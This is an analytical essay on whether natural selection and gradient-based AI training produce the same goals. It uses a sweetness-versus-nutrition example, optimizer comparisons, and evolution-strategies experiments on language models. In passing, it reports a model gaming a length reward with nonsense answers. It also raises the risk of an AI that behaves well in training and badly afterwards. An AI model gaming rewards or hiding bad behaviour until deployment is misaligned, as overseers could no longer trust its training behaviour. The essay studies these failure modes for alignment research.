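In training, nobody could tell these agents apart. Then someone offers them a choice between sucralose, with a sweetness of 1 and no nutrition, and porridge, with a nutrition of 2 and no sweetness. The agent at (5, 5) values the sucralose at 5 and the porridge at 10, so it eats the porridge. The agent at (9, 1) values them at 9 and 2, so it eats the sucralose. It would switch to the porridge only if the porridge had a nutrition of more than 9.

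Neither agent cares about nutrition alone. An agent that did would be at (0, 10), which is only one point on a line of solutions that all score equally well. This supports the pessimists, and it holds for gradient ascent without any appeal to evolution. But how far the agent's goal is from the intended one depends on things other than the gradient.

The starting point helps determine which solution training reaches. Plain gradient ascent raises a and b equally, so the difference between them never changes, and an agent that starts at (4, −4) ends at (9, 1). *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) notes that gradient descent starting from zero on a linear model converges to the solution with the smallest weights. In the example, that solution is (5, 5). *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) cites a similar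 result for wide neural networks, that gradient descent finds a solution close to where it began.

The parametrization, or how the agent stores its numbers, also matters. Suppose the agent stores a number u and multiplies it by 3 to get a. It can still represent the same preferences, but the score is now three times as steep along u as along b, so gradient ascent moves u three times as far as b. Each unit of u adds 3 to a, so a rises nine times as fast as b, and plain gradient ascent reaches (9, 1) without mutation. For the same reason, mutations that are "equally likely in every direction" in u and b are not equally likely in every direction in a and b, so Sourbut's assumption has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen a scale for each parameter.

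Finally, mutations can change several traits together. If the variances stay at 9 and 1 but mutations that raise a tend to lower b, with a covariance of −1, the average step is proportional to (9 − 1, 1 − 1), so b never changes and the agent ends at (10, 0). With a covariance of −2, the agent ends near (11.7, −1.7). It now dislikes nutrition, even though raising b would have improved its score at every step.

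| Training process | Start | Final (a, b) | Value of a food with sweetness 1 and no nutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | (0, 0) | (5, 5) | 5 |
| Plain gradient ascent | (4, −4) | (9, 1) | 9 |
| Plain gradient ascent, a stored as 3u | (0, 0) | (9, 1) | 9 |
| Selection, variances 9 and 1 (average path) | (0, 0) | (9, 1) | 9 |
| Selection, same variances, covariance −1 (average path) | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 10 |

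The proofs leave the starting point and the parametrization free. Sourbut's main theorem assumes equal variances, while the more general formulas allow any covariance matrix. This makes his theorem hard to use in support of Yudkowsky and Soares, because in the example their explanation of the human sweet tooth amounts to saying that a varies more than b, which the theorem rules out. The example also makes selection's task easier than it was historically, since it gives the agent a ready-made measure of nutrition.

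### Drift along the flat direction

Noise affects SGD and natural selection differently here. Sweetness equals nutrition in every training example, so each example pushes a and b by the same amount. SGD therefore keeps the difference between a and b fixed even when its samples are unrepresentative, and from (0, 0) it always reaches (5, 5). Selection on mutations with equal variances reaches (5, 5) only on average. Under logistic selection, on a surface with a constant slope of 5, a typical run ends about 1.2 away from 5 in each number, for example at (6.2, 3.8). As before, smaller mutations don't reduce this error.

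SGD stops once the sum is 10, but a lineage keeps drifting, because a mutant slightly further along the line is exactly as fit as its parent. If mutations have a length of 0.01, a million accepted ones typically shift each number by about 5, enough to go from (5, 5) to (10, 0). The pattern of the noise, which Sourbut considered minor, matters here because the noise acts in the one direction that determines what the agent wants.

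Developers can also remove the flat direction. If one training food in a hundred is sweet but worthless, and the agent loses points for valuing it, only (0, 10) gets a perfect score. Gradient descent moves toward that point from any start, and so does selection on average, as long as the two numbers can vary independently. With squared error, plain gradient descent closes the remaining gap about 400 times more slowly than it first reached the line. Optimists can fairly point out that developers can add whatever examples they like, whereas nobody added sucralose to the ancestral diet to correct human tastes. But developers can do this only for coincidences they have noticed and know how to break.

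### Gradient optimizers rescale directions too

Like selection, AI training usually distorts the gradient, because developers rarely use plain gradient descent. The optimizer Adam, for example, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. In the version of the example that stores a as 3u, this division cancels the extra steepness along u. An idealized Adam raises u and b at the same rate and ends at (7.5, 2.5), whereas plain gradient ascent ended at (9, 1). For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a statement about an optimizer's implicit bias incomplete unless it specifies the parametrization.

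Real networks show the same effect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer used to train DeepSeek-V4 and other models. Muon breaks the update for each layer into independent patterns and gives them all equal strength. The researchers trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and added one bright pixel to each image, in a position that depended on the digit. Either clue was enough to get the right answer, much as either sweetness or nutrition was enough for the agent. They tested the classifiers on images whose pixel was in the position for a different digit. By the end of training, the SGD classifier followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon classifier did the opposite.

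Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by the order of learning. SGD learns the strongest pattern first and weaker ones later, while Muon learns them all at once. When they made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger pattern and Muon had the advantage instead. That may help explain an apparently contrary result in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), where a small coloured patch served as the easy clue. The network trained with SGD relied on the patch and reached 66.6 per cent test accuracy, while the one trained with Adam relied more on the digit and reached 86 per cent. Neither result makes one optimizer the safe choice, because which clue a network relies on also depends on the data.

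These are small image classifiers, and relying on a pixel is very different from having a goal. But all of the optimizers compute their steps from gradients of the training loss. If switching between them can change which of two coinciding features a network relies on, then we can't infer which feature natural selection will favour just from the fact that it also follows a gradient.

Sourbut's doubt that the choice of optimizer matters is justified if the conclusion is only that a trained system may end up with an unintended goal, but the choice matters a good deal for predicting which goal. Ordinary testing may not reveal the difference. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that optimizers used in financial forecasting can select different functions even when their test errors are statistically indistinguishable. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage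 This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to design optimizers for the kind of solution they produce. In one of their examples, small networks that learned several tasks in turn forgot less of the earlier ones with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact, than with Adam.

### Why almost any local search follows the gradient

Nostalgebraist argues that Sourbut's setup made his result inevitable. Mutations in the model have no preferred direction, and they are so small that the fitness surface is effectively a tilted plane. Only the tilt then distinguishes one direction from another. The average step has no sideways component because nothing in the model favors left over right.

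Sourbut had called the appearance of the gradient "basically the heart" of his post, because he assumed only that fitter individuals tend to win. He has a point, since selection determines whether the average step goes uphill, downhill or nowhere, which symmetry alone doesn't. But symmetry and selection are both very common. A hiker in fog who takes short steps at random, and steps back whenever the ground turns out to be lower, also follows the gradient on average. By this standard, nostalgebraist writes, the only optimizers not equivalent to gradient descent would be those that calculate higher derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. Many methods with important differences would then count as equivalent.

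The symmetry argument fails when mutations vary more in some directions than in others, because the uneven variation then also affects which way the agent moves. In the sweetness example, it moves the agent to (9, 1). So the theorem holds only under conditions where it is nearly automatic, and these exclude the conditions that give selection a characteristic effect on goals.

A very general result can still be useful. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) places natural selection and neural networks in one category of processes that build on their earlier successes. His example is a lock with 23 lettered wheels. At one guess per second, finding a particular phrase by pure chance would take about 10²⁵ years, but if each correct letter stays in place, it takes about ten minutes. This explains how random variation can produce something intricate in a reasonable time, but not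 why the target is one phrase rather than another, because any phrase of the same length is equally hard to find. Arthur says that a category covering every process of change would be irrelevant, and that explaining more detail requires more information about the particular process.

### A formula that fits every outcome

Frank's law has the same limitation, and his derivation shows where the missing information belongs. He starts from the Price equation, an identity in evolutionary biology that splits the change in a trait's average value into parts. The part due to selection is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. For a single trait, this covariance equals the slope of relative fitness against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. With several traits, the slope becomes the force **f** in his formula and the variance becomes the metric **M**.

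Frank also interprets **M** as setting a penalty on distance. The best move maximizes the gain in performance minus this penalty, which is larger in directions where the population varies little. In the sweetness example, the penalty for a given change in b is nine times the penalty for the same change in a. Plain gradient ascent penalizes both equally. Both processes obey the law, as would a process that ended at (10, 0), so we can use the law to predict a goal only after determining **M** from other evidence.

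Grimmer makes a similar complaint, calling the law "taxonomic rather than generative" because classifying an optimizer's parts doesn't show which evolutionary mechanisms would produce them. His own derivation doesn't predict a goal either, since whoever applies it largely chooses the variance of each group of genomes.

Measurement could in principle help show which gradient method natural selection resembles most. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, also treats the covariance of a population's traits as a metric, and argues that the answer depends on how this metric relates to the noise in selection. If the metric doesn't depend on the noise, evolution resembles SGD. If it is proportional to the noise covariance, evolution resembles natural gradient descent, which adjusts for the geometry of the parameter space, and if it follows the square root of that covariance,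 evolution resembles Adam. Biologists have measured trait covariances extensively, but Vanchurin says nobody has directly measured the noise covariance, so on his account the answer is still unknown. The experiments with SGD, Adam and Muon suggest that it could matter which method selection resembles.

### Does the bias come from the optimizer at all?

All of this assumes that the optimizer strongly influences which solution a network reaches. In *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, an online exchange from 2023, one participant questioned that assumption, suggesting that a network's inductive bias might come mostly from the map between its parameters and its behavior. The participant asked whether people who like the evolution analogy would then trust it less.

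Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behavior, and some behaviors have vastly more settings than others. In the sweetness example, suppose information about sweetness reaches the agent along nine wires and information about nutrition along one, and each wire has its own weight. The agent's a is now the sum of nine weights, while b is a single weight. Plain gradient ascent from zero raises all ten weights equally and ends at (9, 1). Selection with equal mutations in every weight also gets there, on average. If we instead draw all ten weights at random from the same bell curve centred on zero and keep only the draws that add up to 10, those draws also average a = 9 and b = 1. The wiring produces this result under all three methods, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

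*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) is an early case for this view. It argues that the map from parameters to functions is exponentially biased towards simple functions, and that this bias is probably the main reason trained networks do well on new data, with SGD contributing less. Experiments on randomly sampled networks have since given conflicting results.

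Proofs also give mixed evidence on how much the choice of optimizer matters, because even in a simple setting the answer depends on the shape of the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network that has to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple hidden pattern from a few measurements. The paper compares gradient descent with Guess & Check, which draws random weights until some happen to fit the measurements. It proves that as the network gets wider, Guess & Check gets worse, until it predicts unseen data no better than random weights that ignore the measurements. As a linear network gets deeper, with suitably normalized weights, Guess & Check improves until its predictions are perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout the paper's tests.

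If the map from parameters to behavior largely determines which solutions are found, a proof that selection and SGD take similar steps matters little, because random guessing would find much the same solutions. It would matter more whether genomes map to behavior the way weights do. In the 2023 exchange, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that they don't, and that "simple" means very different things in the two cases. A short change to a genome can set off a very long chain of steps in the body and brain, and selection doesn't penalize this as long as it uses little energy. Deep learning has to find solutions that fit into short circuits, with relatively few steps in sequence. A goal that is simple for a genome to specify may therefore be hard for gradient descent to reach, and vice versa.

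If the optimizer contributes much of the bias, a proof that two optimizers agree could be significant evidence, but only if it covers whatever produces the bias, such as the pattern of the noise, the effect of large steps and the rescaling of directions. The agreement between selection and SGD is weakest or depends on assumptions in these areas. The third premise, that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that gave humans their goals, needs other evidence whether or not the optimizer contributes much of the bias.

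### What people have used the theorem for

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman uses the limit result to argue that gradient descent is better understood as a kind of evolution, and that calculating gradients directly is a far more efficient way to get the same update. He writes that, with a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. The assumptions matter, since the agent with a covariance of −2 lost its taste for nutrition even though the gradient pointed toward a stronger one.

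Sourbut has been modest about what his theorem implies. He wrote it up because some people he talked to readily accepted comparisons between evolution and machine learning, while others would barely consider them. Looking back, he said the main conclusion people want from the comparison is that selecting for things that achieve X doesn't necessarily produce things that want X. He guessed that tightening the mathematics "sort of shores up" this conclusion, but he had never thought it needed shoring up and wasn't sure a proof would persuade anyone who rejected it.

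His doubt seems justified. The example of the agent that cannot tell sweetness from nutrition already illustrates the point for gradient descent, and the argument does not depend on evolution having happened. Humans are still a useful example for anyone who finds the abstract version hard to believe, but they were already useful in that way before there was a proof.

Nostalgebraist doubts that anyone can establish a stronger connection between the two processes than that both "do local optimization and involve randomness". This is slightly unfair, because under Sourbut's assumptions the steps also point systematically up the gradient. The theorem counters the claim that blind mutation and calculated gradients have nothing in common, but it does much less to counter the more common criticism that the two processes change different things.

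On more specific questions, such as which inductive biases a network will have, Sourbut expects direct evidence to override the comparison with natural selection quite easily. 1a3orn thinks even a little knowledge of deep learning is enough to override it. Sourbut is less sure that researchers know enough yet, and where they don't, he still regards natural selection as "one good prior to reason from".

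## Experiments that train the same network by mutation and by gradient

The limit proofs don't settle whether mutation and gradient descent find the same solutions at practical mutation and population sizes. Several groups have tested this by training the same network on the same task both ways, using networks with 90 to several billion weights. When mutations are tiny, the average of many runs follows gradient descent almost exactly. With larger mutations or small populations, the two methods often reach similar scores with very different weights. Few of the experiments test which goal or feature the trained network follows when two coincide.

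### Small networks

Whitelam and colleagues tested their derivation on a 90-weight network trained to reproduce one wave of a sine curve from 1,000 points. Each round of mutation changed each weight by about 0.0000025, and they kept only mutations that did not raise the loss. The mutating network needed ten million rounds to cover what gradient descent covered in a million steps. Single runs fluctuated around gradient descent's path, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, weight by weight, with some discrepancy in the largest weights.

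A deeper network with 7,489 weights gave the same result, and the average of 100 mutation runs was essentially identical to the network gradient descent produced. Larger mutations made the match worse, and past a certain size, averaging more runs would not restore the match. When some harmful mutations also survived, single runs looked little like gradient descent, although the average still followed it.

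Whitelam and colleagues infer from this match that networks trained by the two methods will also generalize alike, but they did not test this. The inference holds only to the extent that the weights are the same, and people who train a network by mutation normally keep a single run, whose weights may differ. Their task was also unlikely to reveal a difference in generalization, because the 1,000 points cover the whole curve, so any two networks that fit them will give almost the same outputs along it.

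Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network with 9,854 weights to classify handwritten digits, without averaging over runs. At each step they tried 20 random changes and kept the best. With settings copied directly from SGD, accuracy passed 60 per cent after 800 steps, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This supports their prediction that random search needs few tries per step, but it is not evidence that random search learns what SGD learns.

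They also found that the angles between changes that improved the same network were indistinguishable from the angles between random changes, so two helpful changes were usually unrelated. At the start of training, about half of all random changes helped. Two runs can therefore improve in unrelated ways from the first step.

### Evolution strategies as noisy gradient descent

Evolution strategies (ES) use information from every mutant, including the bad ones. The algorithm makes N mutants of one parent, scores each, and moves the parent by

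α × (1/N) × the sum of (score × mutation),

where α sets the step size. Mutations that score well pull the parent toward them, and if the scores are measured relative to their average, mutations that score badly push it away.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how closely these steps match the gradient in a digit classifier with 3,274,634 weights. At each step they scored 10,000 mutants, with a typical change of 0.002 per weight, and calculated the exact gradient on the same batch of images. The ES step's correlation with that gradient was only 3.9 per cent, while gradients from two different batches correlated at 39 per cent. Yet after 2,000 steps ES reached 96.99 per cent accuracy, against 98.69 per cent for SGD.

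Such a weak correlation is enough because progress along the gradient adds up faster than random errors do, as in Sourbut's model. To check this, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to SGD until its steps correlated with the gradient as weakly as those of ES. The two learning curves were nearly identical, down to small fluctuations caused by the batches of images. At this mutation size, ES behaves like SGD with extra noise, and it keeps the patterned batch noise that nostalgebraist found missing from Sourbut's model.

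The noisy version of SGD also let the researchers predict what larger populations would achieve. A correlation of 20 per cent gave 98.99 per cent accuracy after 40,000 steps, close to SGD's 99.11 per cent. Reaching that correlation took about 274,000 mutants per step. That is 27 times as many mutants for five times the correlation, so the correlation grew roughly with the square root of the number of mutants, as happens when random errors are averaged.

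Zhang and colleagues then gave each mutant its own random sample of images. Accuracy after 2,000 steps rose from 96.99 to 97.44 per cent, and the learning curve became much smoother than SGD's, because averaging over the mutants also averaged over their samples. If batch noise helps determine which solution SGD reaches, it has less influence in this version of ES.

### Large mutations favor robust solutions

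Finite-difference methods estimate a slope by making tiny changes and measuring their effect. Joel Lehman and colleagues argued in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) that ES optimizes a different quantity, because its mutations need not be tiny. It increases the average score of the mutants around the parent, so it favors weights that can change slightly with little loss of score.

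Suppose an objective has two peaks. One is high but narrow, with a score of 10 − 100x² at a distance x from its top. The other is lower but broad, with a score of 9 − 5x². If mutations have a standard deviation of σ, the average scores around the peaks are 10 − 100σ² and 9 − 5σ². The narrow peak has the higher average when σ = 0.02 (9.96 against about 9.00), but the broad peak does when σ = 0.2 (8.8 against 6). A proof that takes σ to zero cannot show this preference for broad peaks, because the preference vanishes in that limit.

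Lehman and colleagues compared evolution strategies (ES) with finite differences on a network of nearly 167,000 weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ES networks were more robust to changes in their weights.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) seems to contradict this, but both results can be true because the size of the changes matters more than the method's name. The paper gives a short proof that the two methods' steps become the same as the population grows. The proof compares ES with differences measured over mutations of the same size, which also average over a wide neighborhood.

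The same effect appears in simulated evolution. Grimmer cites experiments on artificial-life platforms in which high mutation rates favored organisms that tolerated mutations over those with the highest peak fitness, a result known as "survival of the flattest". But a network can tolerate mutations without having learned the intended rule. Kucharavy and colleagues trained digit classifiers on eight of the ten digits and found that those on broader peaks coped better with corrupted images but handled the two unseen digits no better. The classifiers differed in architecture and training settings, but all used the same optimizer.

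Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, worked out how small mutations must be for ES to follow the gradient in large networks. In a network with d weights, a mutation's total length is about σ√d, where σ is the typical change to each weight, so σ has to shrink faster than 1/√d as d grows. If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the average step includes an extra term that depends on how the surface's curvature changes. If σ shrinks more slowly, that term can overwhelm the gradient.

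The shape of the mutations also affects how closely the average step follows the gradient. Sarkar and colleagues save computing power with a method called EGGROLL, which can build each layer's mutation from two lists of random numbers instead of one number per weight. Kaya and Hashemi's *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) shows that the method's average step is a transformed version of the gradient of the averaged score. On quadratic surfaces the transformation has no effect and the step follows the gradient exactly, whatever the size of the mutations, but on more complicated surfaces it may not.

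### Language models

Since 2025, several groups have compared ES with reinforcement learning for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). The reinforcement learning method is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses gradients. The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. ES needed only 30 mutants per step and outscored GRPO on all seven. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same ES code on two smaller models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan,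 2026) found ES slightly ahead on all four of its tasks when ES ran for 300 steps.

| Countdown accuracy (per cent) | Model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7 1.5B | 35 | 23 |
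| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 78.6 | 74.5 |

On the Llama model, both groups that tried ES got about the same score with it, but one group's GRPO score was more than double the other's, so the disagreement there is mostly about how well each group ran GRPO. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation caused this. Sarkar and colleagues gave both methods the same hardware and time, which favored ES because it could process 1,024 answers at once and GRPO only 64. These experiments show that a few dozen mutants per step can improve a model with billions of weights, which many researchers had thought impractical, but they don't establish that either method is better in general.

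Sarkar and colleagues also trained a language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 mutants per step. It predicted unseen text somewhat better than a model trained by SGD (3.40 bits per byte versus 3.58) but used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two models had different architectures, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the optimizer.

### Similar accuracy from very different weights

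Hoy and colleagues also measured how training changed the weights. After training on Countdown, ES had moved the model's weights a distance of 87.28 from their starting point, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. GRPO left about 88 per cent of the weights practically unchanged, while ES left less than 4 per cent.

Most of that distance is random drift. ES rescales the scores to the same spread at every step, so chance differences between mutants move the weights even in directions that make no difference to the task. In a network where every direction is like that, the expected squared distance after T steps is

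α²Td/N.

With Hoy and colleagues' settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d of about 4 billion), this comes to a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 87. After 400 steps the formula gives a distance of 173, and the measured distance was 173.00.

The individual mutations were also far from infinitesimal. Hoy and colleagues used σ = 0.0015, which put each mutant a distance of about 95 from its parent in parameter space. That is nearly a hundred times as far as GRPO moved the model during all of its Countdown training.

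The directions of the two updates were also almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. If ES had made all of GRPO's changes and then added random drift, the similarity would have been about 1/87, or 0.011. So ES probably improved the model through other changes, unless most of GRPO's update was unnecessary. Yet blending the two sets of weights in any proportion caused no large drop in accuracy. In terms of the earlier two-valley example, both methods ended far apart on the nearly flat floor of the same valley.

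A region where the loss is flat for one task may not be flat for others. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with ES and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found that the score on a commonsense test fell by about 10 per cent during ES training on Countdown, and kept falling after the Countdown score had stopped improving. With GRPO, it stayed stable. But in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, ES improved instruction following by 2.2 points while GRPO reduced it by 1.3, and the effects on other tasks varied widely between runs.

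This is the same drift that moved a lineage along the line of equally good agents in the sweetness example. The reward measured only the new task, so ES could damage old skills without penalty. Gradient training disturbed them less, even though Hoy and colleagues had turned off the usual penalty for departing from the original model. That gives optimists some reason to hope that good dispositions from earlier training will survive later training on something else, though bad dispositions might survive just as well.

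The drift shrinks as the population grows, so it is not inherent in mutation. By the same formula, using 1,048,576 mutants per step instead of 30 would reduce the distance from 87 to about 0.5, less than the distance GRPO moved.

### A reward for short answers

In one comparison, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions concisely. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, not on whether the answer was right. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered with short strings of nonsense symbols. A larger penalty prevented this.

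ES had no such penalty, and Qiu and colleagues saw no nonsense answers in its runs. Its average rewards of 0.889 and 0.919 were higher than the 0.867 and 0.871 of the GRPO settings that produced nonsense, so lower reward does not explain the difference.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick is less useful to ES if small changes to the weights break it, because ES favors weights whose surrounding mutants also score well. They also point out that GRPO chooses each word fragment at random during training, which gives it many chances to find a trick. Their ES models always chose the most likely fragment. The second explanation does not involve mutation itself, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

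If mutation resists such tricks better, the example of human evolution would understate this risk in AI training. A result from one model and one reward is too little to support that conclusion. The result also covers only questions much like those used in training, and a model that gives sensible short answers to them might still be following a rule other than the intended one.

### Networks found by random guessing

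Two optimizers may also produce similar networks because most weight settings that fit the data behave alike. Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by drawing weights at random until a network classified all its training images correctly. With small training sets, these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by SGD. In those cases, the architecture and the data were enough to explain why the randomly drawn networks generalized.

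Guessing becomes impractical as the number of examples grows, so the method cannot test large models. Its results also may not extrapolate to them, because Alexander and colleagues proved that the success of guessing depends on the network's shape. The language-model experiments support the opposite conclusion from Chiang and colleagues' result. ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy on the trained tasks but left the models with different amounts of general knowledge, so the optimizer affected behavior that the reward didn't measure.

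Equal accuracy on new images would not show that two networks use the same features either, if the same clues occur together in those images as in the training images.

### A test that would separate the goals

These experiments differ from natural selection in several ways that limit what we can learn about it from them. The algorithms change the weights directly, whereas natural selection changes genes. ES combines all its mutants into a single new parent, and as Zhang and colleagues note, no natural population mates hundreds or thousands of individuals at once. Most of the algorithms also mutate every weight by the same typical amount. Grimmer similarly criticizes Kucharavy and colleagues' method because its changes have no preferred direction, whereas the variation in a real population does.

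The fine-tuning experiments have two further problems. Their models had already learned language through gradient descent before ES began. GRPO and ES also explore differently, so a difference in their results may come from that rather than from whether they use gradients.

A more direct test could use Hubinger and colleagues' maze, where every training door is red. Researchers would train the same small network to reach the door twice from the same starting weights, once by gradient and once by mutation. Both methods would have to increase the same expected reward, with the agent choosing its moves in the same way. The researchers would stop each run at the same success rate, say 95 per cent, however many steps it took. They would then test both agents in new mazes with a blue door and a red object at equal distances, and record which one each agent reached first. Reaching neither would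 count as a failure of ability.

Comparing one run of each method would provide little evidence, because each method may produce door-seekers on some runs and red-seekers on others. With 100 runs of each, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of about 15 percentage points or more in the share of red-seekers.

Three more versions would help to explain any difference:

- SGD with added noise, matched to the mutation runs as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, would show how much of the difference comes from noise alone.
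- Adam would show whether switching from gradient to mutation matters more than switching between two gradient methods.
- Larger mutations in the weights that carry color would test whether uneven variation pushes agents toward red things, as the sweetness example suggests it should.

If 80 per cent of agents sought red things under every version, the network and the mazes would largely determine the goal, and results from mutation would be a good guide to results from gradient descent, at least for that network. If 80 per cent did so under mutation but 20 per cent under gradient descent, we could not infer one method's goals from the other's, even if their training scores matched perfectly.

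Researchers could use existing methods to run a version that takes less compute. Dragutinović and colleagues have built a test in which a classifier can rely on either a digit or a bright pixel, and Zhang and colleagues have shown that ES can train digit classifiers to 99 per cent accuracy. Training the classifier from the first study with ES would show whether mutation favors the digit or the pixel.

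## Genomes, brains and weights: what each process changes, and how fast

Natural selection, unlike gradient descent or the mutations in these experiments, changes behavior only through genes. Genes affect how a brain is wired, how it learns and which experiences it finds rewarding, and the brain then learns many of its wants. Optimists and pessimists about AI both think this difference is very important, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

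### From a gene to a want

Suppose one gene sets how much pleasure, r, an animal gets from a sweet meal. While the animal is young, its brain develops a desire for sweetness, w, in proportion to that pleasure and to the number of sweet meals it eats each week. If it eats two a week, w = 2r. Suppose also that animals with w = 10 leave the most offspring. Selection will then move the gene toward r = 5.

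Sourbut's theorem covers this process as long as small changes in the gene have small, smooth effects on fitness. But it describes the path of the gene, not the path of the desire. Selection reaches the desire only through the gene, so the slope it follows is a product:

(change in fitness per unit of w) × (change in w per unit of r).

The brain's learning and the animal's surroundings determine the second factor, which here is 2.

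If sweet food becomes twice as common, so that w = 4r, animals with the same gene grow up with a desire of 20 instead of 10. Their desire has doubled within a lifetime without any genetic change. Selection will eventually bring r down to 2.5, but if it closes 1 per cent of the gap in each generation, it needs 69 generations to close half of it. At 20 years per generation, that is almost 1,400 years. If gradient descent adjusted w directly to raise the same score, and also closed 1 per cent of the gap per step, it would also need 69 steps, but each step would be one batch of data, and the whole correction might take minutes. The two corrections are alike in the proofs because time there is measured in steps, not years.

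The brain may also follow a gradient as it learns, though participants in these debates disagree about that. If it does, the equivalence would hold at both levels. Selection would change genes in the direction that increases fitness, and learning would change the connections between neurons in the direction that increases reward. Whether the animal wants things that help it reproduce would still depend on how closely reward tracks fitness.

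In the 2023 online exchange about whether evolution predicts anything about AI, 1a3orn wrote that evolution "does not grow minds, it grows hyperparameters for minds". Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. In 1a3orn's example, a child eats ice cream, gets a reward and comes to like it, so the liking is exactly what the brain's training signal reinforced. 1a3orn argues that misalignment looks a lot less likely when seen this way.

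Others replied that the ice cream example judges people by the standard of natural selection, not by that of their own reward circuits. Eating ice cream succeeds by the brain's standard, though at least sometimes it fails by selection's. Someone who has learned to enjoy licking cold things and then licks a frozen metal pole would fail by the brain's own standard.

The relevant comparison depends on what developers control. If they write the reward, an AI that acquires a bad habit the way people acquire a taste for ice cream must first show the habit in training and be rewarded for it, so developers would have a chance to notice. The ice cream example gives no reason to expect the much more serious danger of an AI that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards.

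### Does direct access remove the slack?

Another participant in these discussions turned 1a3orn's point into an argument about control. Selection acts on a genome through its remote effects on what a brain learns and does, in surroundings that selection doesn't control. This indirection leaves "slack", which allowed large-brained humans with language to change course much faster than selection could respond. SGD has no such slack by default, because it directly changes a model's associations and reflexes. Developers who control the training data can therefore shape the model's circuits as they like.

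Sourbut thought this much too strong, and pointed out that AI training often has an indirect step too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the model that talks to users. Sourbut compares the reward model to the more hard-coded parts of a brain, and the model it trains to the parts that learn flexibly. In the sweet-meal example, this means people adjust r, and r shapes w. The structures are similar, but the delay is much shorter in AI training because developers can retrain a reward model during a single project.

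The agent that came to value sweetness suggests a more basic reply. Gradient ascent set its values directly, with no genome or reward model in between, but valuing sweetness scored the same as valuing nutrition. Direct access lets developers correct a fault quickly once it affects the score, but doesn't make the fault affect the score.

Quintin Pope, a critic of arguments from evolution, makes the optimists' case in terms of white-box and black-box optimization. A black-box method tries changes and observes the results, while a white-box method uses the system's internals to calculate which changes will help. Pope argues that white-box methods give better control even when the person using them has no idea how the system works inside.

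The proofs qualify this claim. In the limit, mutation and gradient descent have the same average direction, so the advantage of gradient descent is that it takes less computation and follows that direction more precisely. The million-parameter example showed that this is a huge advantage for raising the score. Whether it also gives better control of goals depends on how well the score represents the goal, and neither method can improve that.

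### Which part of AI training corresponds to a lifetime?

The argument about slack relies on the assumption that gradient descent is the counterpart of natural selection. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, asked why people make that assumption. Selection produced the brain's architecture, initial state and learning rules, such as one that adjusts a connection according to the timing of the neurons' signals. AI developers choose all three for their models, with gradient descent as the learning rule. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to the brain's learning rules, which selection produced.

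Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its bearing on AI safety, replied that this is basically correct. His post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code for training a model, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. In this comparison, the only counterpart to natural selection is the programmers, who may use an automated search to choose a few settings.

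Byrnes expects people to keep designing learning algorithms by hand. Automated search is good at producing things that are very complicated and quick to test, such as a program that recognizes trucks. Learning algorithms are simpler, since they rest on a few general principles, and slower to test, since they can take weeks to run. Charlie Steiner, who also answered CuriousApe11, was less sure. He suggested that future systems may do much more learning about how to learn, in which case evolution might be the better comparison.

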